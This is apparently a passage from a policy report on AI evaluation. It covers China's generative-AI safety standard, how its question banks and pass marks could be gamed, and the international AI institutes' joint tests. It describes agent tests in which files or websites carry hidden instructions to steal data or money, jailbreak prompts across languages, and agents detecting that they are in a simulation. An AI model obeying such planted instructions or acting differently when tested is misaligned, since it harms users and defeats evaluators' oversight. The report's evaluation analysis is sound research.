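Three of the risks are mainly political: subverting the state, harming national security or the national image, and promoting separatism. An accurate account of a government failure could harm the national image, so a model may have to be less truthful to avoid this risk. Rules against "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws" can protect the public or the government, depending on who decides what is false or illegal.

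Most of the other risks in the standard would be familiar to a European or American regulator. Many democracies also restrict the promotion of terrorism, and copyright and privacy are legal problems for AI developers everywhere. The discrimination group is narrower than it looks because the test covers only what a model writes, so a model could answer every question about women politely and still rank their job applications below men's.

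The standard's list of 31 risks does not name any of the four that signatories of the EU's code must assess, which include risks from chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably count as endangering health or as prohibited content, but the developer doesn't have to include any questions about them. A pass is therefore evidence that a model's answers are mostly acceptable to the Chinese authorities, but it provides little evidence about whether the model poses the dangers covered by the EU code.

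### How often a weak model would pass

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 questions and needs 900 acceptable answers. If the true share of acceptable answers is $p$ and each question is an independent draw, the chance of passing is

$$P(X \ge 900)=\sum_{k=900}^{1000}\binom{1000}{k}p^k(1-p)^{1000-k}.$$

The reference method includes one check by people and one by software. The last column is based on the assumptions that the checks use separate samples and that the software gives the same results as people would.

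| True share of acceptable answers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 2.7% | Below 0.1% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 92% | 99% | 98% |

With a sample of 1,000 questions, the test distinguishes quite well between a model that answers 88% of questions acceptably and one that answers 92% acceptably. A model exactly at the 90% limit has close to an even chance of passing. If the standard required 95% confidence that the true share is above 90%, a model would need 916 acceptable answers. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, so chance affects the result less, and the 88% model would pass a single check about 0.4% of the time.

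The standard does not limit the number of attempts. With a very large question bank, a developer whose model answers 88% of questions acceptably could test it on ten new samples and have a 24% chance of passing at least once.

Choosing the questions would be far more effective. The bank should contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 on each of the other 14, or 1,130 in all. That leaves the developer free to choose the subjects of the remaining 870. If the model gives acceptable answers to 85% of the 1,130 and the developer picks easy questions for the rest, which it handles well 99% of the time, its overall score is

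$$\frac{0.85\times1130+0.99\times870}{2000}\approx 91\%.$$

The standard calls for a "representative" question bank but measures this by subject, not difficulty. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it. It does not require developers to keep the training questions separate from those in the final test, so a model could score well by learning the answers.

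A single average can also hide a serious weakness. If a bank of 2,000 questions contains 50 about terrorism, a model that fails all 50 and no others scores 97.5%. Separate pass marks for the most serious risks would fix this with little extra work.

### Who tests the model

If the developer's own test were the only one, these gaps would make the pass marks nearly worthless. But officials also test the model, according to the Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in the southern city. Filing there works as follows:

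1. The company gets the forms from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It assesses its service and prepares documents, including its safety report, rules for labelling data, blocked keywords and test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office test accounts, some with its extra content controls switched on and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company adjusts it and applies again.
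5. The national office carries out its own review and, if satisfied, issues a filing number.

The official test should be harder to game than the developer's own because the company may not know the questions. Bit Wise, who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found no public account of what officials test, but everyone interviewed agreed that content was the main concern. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that officials asked the models about sensitive political topics and President Xi Jinping.

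Companies that fail get limited help. Under the Guangzhou guide, they should follow the provincial office's feedback. But an employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times that its model had failed for unknown reasons and passed only after months of "guessing and adjusting", Marketing-Interactive reports. Specialist agencies now coach companies for the tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. The summary describes a 2,000-question exam, but in the standard 2,000 is the minimum size of the question bank that each company writes for itself.

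Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. According to Bit Wise, Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who have observed that many firms merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan thinks regulators run a licensing system in practice. The repeated official tests before launch support Sheehan's view. One lawyer said that a company cannot really fail because it can always adjust its model and try again, but its service stays off the market in the meantime.

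Total filings rose from 190 in August 2024, according to Bit Wise, to 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration for products that run on a model already on file. The Guangzhou guide exempts these applications from submitting a safety report.

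The government publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a pass rate or tell how many models improved between attempts. Officials also act after launch. The first stage of a CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a digest by the law firm Merits and Tree. That total covers violations in general, so it does not show how many products lacked a filing.

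### What studies of the models show

*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the official tests. Researchers from Tongji University in Shanghai put 2,303 questions in Chinese to 20 models. Three other language models judged the answers against TC260-003, with corrections from legal experts. The researchers took 2,100 of the questions from a set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft the standard, and wrote the other 203 about China's constitution.

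Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Claude 4.5 gave acceptable answers to 98.3% of the questions, slightly more than the Chinese model Qwen3 at 98.0%. Two older Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B and Yi-34B, reached 86.4% and 73.2%. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on questions about the constitution and socialist core values and narrower on commercial violations. Foreign developers therefore already train for much of what the standard measures.

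The judgements were less certain than a percentage makes them seem. Three legal experts independently labelled 249 of the answers, and their agreement was moderate to good, at 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If a model scores close to a 90% limit, the choice of judge could easily decide whether it passes.

Two other studies tested models on political requests directly. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. The differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were simply weaker. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared otherwise identical requests about China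 and about foreign countries, and found that Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse those about China. But the gap between refusal rates for political and other requests showed no statistically significant difference between Chinese and American models.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the standard. Pan and Xu warn that theirs does not establish that regulation caused the censorship, and China controlled online speech long before TC260 wrote tests for chatbots. Comparing versions of the same model before and after filing would provide better evidence. The regulator may have the records needed for that comparison, but outsiders do not.

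### Influence abroad

Foreign companies meet China's rules when they want Chinese customers. In *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, Tate (2026) reported in July that Chinese regulators had approved Apple's AI features, reportedly with Alibaba and Baidu as partners. Apple gained access to the Chinese market on local terms, but this does not show that it changed its products elsewhere.

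China is also building institutions through which its approach could spread. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* describes cooperation frameworks through the United Nations, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and a network with Southeast Asian countries. According to Merits and Tree, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Joining one of these bodies does not mean adopting the 90% mark or the list of risks. It is conjecture that other governments will copy them, though one that already censors the internet might find a ready-made test attractive.

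The standard's approach could also spread abroad through ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Chinese experts could propose the method of question banks and samples without the political content. If accepted, such a proposal would spread the testing method but not China's view of what a model may say. The full list, with its political content, would struggle at ISO, where about a quarter of the votes cast can block a draft. WTO rules do not oblige other countries to use GB/T 45654 while it remains a national standard.

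Chinese models are already used abroad. DeepSeek had 96.88 million monthly users worldwide in April 2025, according to *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*. The Chinese test applies to the model without outside filters, so a developer that uses one model for every market may carry the trained behaviour abroad. This would be a Chinese version of the Brussels effect. Pan and Xu's results fit this explanation, since the language of the question mattered less than where the model came from. But *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026), which tested how 19 models describe political figures, found a division between Chinese models focused on the domestic market and those focused on international users. Some developers may therefore adapt their models for foreign customers.

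The United States has responded with its own tests. *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (Pakistan Today, July 2025) reported that the State and Commerce Departments were putting standard questions to Chinese models in Chinese and English to measure how closely the answers followed Beijing's official positions. An answer that helps a model pass in China could therefore count against it in the US tests.

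## Joint testing by government AI institutes: whether one country's test result holds in another

China and the United States can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot because they want different answers from it. Governments that want the same answers can also disagree, because a model's score depends partly on how a laboratory runs the test. Before relying on a British test report, a Japanese regulator needs some assurance that a Japanese laboratory would have got roughly the same result. Government AI institutes have studied this in three joint exercises and found that small differences in method can change a result by several percentage points.

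### The network of institutes

The American institute now called CAISI founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

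In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. NIST describes more political aims for the US, saying that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

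The network cannot order a company to change a model, and its exercises were mainly trials of method:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, a multilingual knowledge test | Up to 699 risky or borderline prompts per language; hacking tests | 156 agent tasks per language; 119 hacking tasks |
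| Languages | 14 in the knowledge test | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Who ran the models | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each; UK for hacking | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
| Who judged the answers | Software, against known answers | A language model and people | Two language models and people; for hacking, whether the agent found a hidden text |

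### Three laboratories and one model

The first exercise came closest to a direct comparison. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, the same set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

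The teams shared their code and logs to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and used different software to pick out the final number. Once they had aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

In the reading test, the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. With basic instructions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the British institute's test and 77.5 in the Singaporean institute's. It scored 82.7 in the American institute's test, which used detailed instructions and let the model reason first. All three scores are valid, but the lower two estimate how the model performs for someone who makes little effort, and the highest estimates how well it can perform with help. The highest score is more useful for a test of dangerous abilities, since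 a determined attacker would also try to improve the instructions.

### The same question in ten languages

The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards hold in other languages. The institutes translated prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore ran the tests, a language model judged the answers, and native speakers reviewed them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

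The judge affected some results as much as the language did. Its ratings differed from people's on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because an answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people rated 81 unacceptable, while the judge rated only 41 unacceptable, all among those 81. The share of acceptable answers was about 80% by the human ratings and 90% by the judge's. A government with a pass mark of 85% would have rejected the model using the human ratings and approved it using the judge's.

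The true gap may have been wider, because the Japanese reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while making their own. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The French reviewer thought they contained usable instructions, but the English reviewer did not.

Even a perfectly translated prompt can test different things in two places if their laws differ. The Canadian team found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. The poem is still protected in the EU, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

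Australia and Japan repeated the tests in Mandarin and Japanese on their own computing systems to see whether the set-up affected the results. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no figures for how closely their results matched Singapore's, although this comparison bears most directly on whether a result would hold in another country.

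### Agents are harder to compare

In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents that could use tools such as email or a bank account. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. All the tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. These rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. A pass rate of 40% therefore does not mean that the agent did harm in the other 60% of tasks.

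A model could also seem safer in a language because it was less capable in it. The smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. The Canadian team, which reviewed the Farsi results, thought the model was worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, rather than more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a good result for one version might not hold for the next.

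Translating the agent tests was harder than translating the chatbot tests because the institutes also had to translate parts of the tools' code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent could fail because of the mismatch. In the Hindi version, Singapore's team also replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one, which made the task more realistic for Indian users but less comparable with the original.

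The two automated judges disagreed with people more often than the judge in the earlier exercise had. Depending on the language, one disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements arose when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People failed the agent for starting the task, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin, so a laboratory could not correct their results with the same adjustment in every language.

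Each language had only 156 tasks and a single run, so chance alone could move a pass rate by about 8 percentage points either way. The larger model's English pass rate is 57% in the Canadian team's analysis and 60% in the French team's, perhaps because the teams treated unclear cases differently. In English, the agents also seemed to detect that they were in a simulation at least seven times. More recent models detect tests more often, which limits what any fixed test can show.

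### Which settings mattered

The British institute led the hacking tests. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran them, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) records, and Australia was the third. After agreeing on a common set-up, each varied some of the settings:

| What the institutes changed | Effect on hacking success |
|---|---|
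| Set of tasks | One model solved about 68% of tasks in the easier set and 11% in the harder one |
| Wording of the instructions | Lowered scores by up to about 6 percentage points, but not significantly in the overall analysis |
| Randomness of the model's output, known as temperature | At the highest setting, one model's score on the easier set was about 39% below its score at the lowest |
| Limit on how much the model could read and write | Doubling it produced almost no extra successes |
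| Removing one tool | No significant effect overall, since the agents usually found a way round |

A laboratory could not have predicted this pattern from the other tests. South Korea also varied the temperature in the tests on fraud and data leaks and found no significant effect. Seah and colleagues therefore recommend trying several settings on a few tasks before the full test.

Faults in the tests could also lower a score. A search of the logs found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One task's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Two laboratories using the same faulty task would agree on a score that underestimates the model.

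### Taking part without running the tests

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced each institute's role through the published reports. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya translated prompts and reviewed answers, but there is no record that either ran a model. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and Singapore ran and scored them by its own method. The reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and Canada and Kenya may have preferred these roles.

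Dividing the work was efficient, but it weakens the exercises as evidence that one country's results hold in another. In 2024, three institutes independently ran the same mathematics test. In the later multilingual tests, one institute produced most of the answers and the others reviewed them. The later tests therefore show whether reviewers agree about an answer, but not whether another laboratory would have got the same answer from the model. Dividing the work this way also left some languages with little local scrutiny. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and no Indian institute took part.

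### The guidance that followed

In February 2026 the network published eight points its members agreed on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check transcripts for faults and estimate uncertainty. The members did not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be, or on how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it.

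Fuller guidance followed in July. NAAIMES (2026), as the network abbreviates its new name, wrote it for the outside evaluators whom governments and businesses rely on. It covers automated tests, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes as scoring each item without direct human judgement. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) outlines its four parts:

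1. Define the purpose of the test and choose suitable benchmarks.
2. Keep the model's settings and the scoring criteria comparable between tests.
3. Work on the instructions and set-up until the model performs at the level relevant to the test's purpose.
4. Keep proper logs and look for common faults.

The second part of the guidance covers the length limits and scoring software that had made the first mathematics results differ. The guidance builds on NIST's AI 800-2, a document on automated benchmark tests, so the other nine members have received American methods through a voluntary text. The next topic is agents. Adan and colleagues found only three published exercises by October 2026, all from before the guidance, so there is no public evidence yet that laboratories following it get results closer to one another's.

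### AI Verify and what a crosswalk proves

Singapore began building tools for comparable testing before the network existed. In 2022 its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched AI Verify, which combines questions about a company's processes with software that tests the AI system. It covers 11 principles, including fairness, robustness and transparency, but sets no pass marks. A company can run it on its own product, in which case the result is a first-party assessment. Singapore later added Moonshot, a toolkit for testing language models, which its institute used in the joint exercises.

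Singapore has also published crosswalks that match AI Verify to the NIST framework and to ISO/IEC 42001. These save work, because a company can use the same records to answer similar questions under each framework, but they cannot show that the company's test results are good enough.

The pharmacy chatbot from the section on NIST makes the difference clear. A clean test on 3,000 questions put the upper limit for dangerous answers at about 0.1%, just within the company's tolerance under Measure 2.6. Suppose the company now launches the chatbot in Japan. To save time, a language model judges 3,000 Japanese answers and also finds nothing dangerous. A crosswalk would match this test to Measure 2.6 just as well as the first one. But if the judge catches only 41 of every 81 bad answers, as in the Japanese results above, the upper limit becomes

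$$p \approx \frac{3}{3000 \times 41/81} \approx 0.2\%.$$

That is twice the company's tolerance. The crosswalk correctly shows that both tests address the same requirement, but the Japanese test does not meet it.

In 2025 Singapore went beyond matching documents with its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired companies that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms. The testers examined whole applications in the settings where people used them. These tests give better evidence about a particular product than a general benchmark does, but the result of a test designed for one hospital's software is hard to compare with another hospital's.

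### Testing standards at ISO and the IEC

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is writing ISO/IEC 42119, a series of standards on testing. In 2025 it published an overview that applies general software testing standards to AI. At the end of that year it was still preparing parts on red-teaming and on assessing systems that generate text.

A standard could settle many of the details that made the institutes' scores differ, such as how to extract an answer and how many times to run a test. For temperature and instructions, it would do better to prescribe how a laboratory chooses the settings than to fix the same ones for every model, because the same change affected models differently in the hacking tests.

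### What mutual recognition would need

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts test results from another country without repeating the tests. Article 6 of the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade asks members to accept each other's conformity assessments where possible, even if the procedures differ, provided they give equivalent assurance. For many ordinary products, governments rely on accredited laboratories, which follow the standard ISO/IEC 17025 and regularly compare their results with those of other laboratories.

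For AI, these comparisons would need reference tests, in which every laboratory puts the same questions to the same model. Models with published weights work best for this because each laboratory can keep an identical copy, whereas a company can change a model behind an online service without notice.

Laboratories in other fields often check their agreement by dividing the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

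$$E_n=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt{U_1^2+U_2^2}}.$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the results, and each $U$ is usually twice the standard error. A value between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. In the first joint exercise the American institute reported 96.4 ± 0.5 for mathematics and the British one 94.8 ± 0.6. These margins match the standard errors for a test of GSM8K's size, 1,319 questions, so

$$E_n=\frac{96.4-94.8}{\sqrt{1.0^2+1.2^2}}\approx 1.02.$$

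Even after the teams had aligned their methods, their results narrowly missed agreement. For the reading test, where the margins were 0.3 and 0.4, the same calculation gives 9.4. The margins accounted for chance but not for the choice of instructions, which affected the results far more. A laboratory that wants others to rely on its figure should therefore repeat the test with several reasonable set-ups and include the spread in its stated uncertainty. Singapore's institute gave no margin, so nobody can check its results this way.

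Secrecy is another obstacle. Another laboratory can repeat a test only if it has the questions, but a developer that obtains them can train its model to pass. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, an article by Canada's AI institute, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute would still withhold sensitive details, such as test data on weapons. Accredited laboratories could exchange such data in confidence, but governments would have to trust each other with it.

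The laboratories would also need enough computing power and access to the models. If only a few rich countries could run the tests, the others would have to accept foreign results they could not check.

Governments that trusted each other's measurements could still set different pass marks. If a laboratory found that 92% of a model's answers were acceptable, give or take one percentage point, a government that required 90% could approve the model and one that required 95% could reject it. Neither would need to repeat the test.
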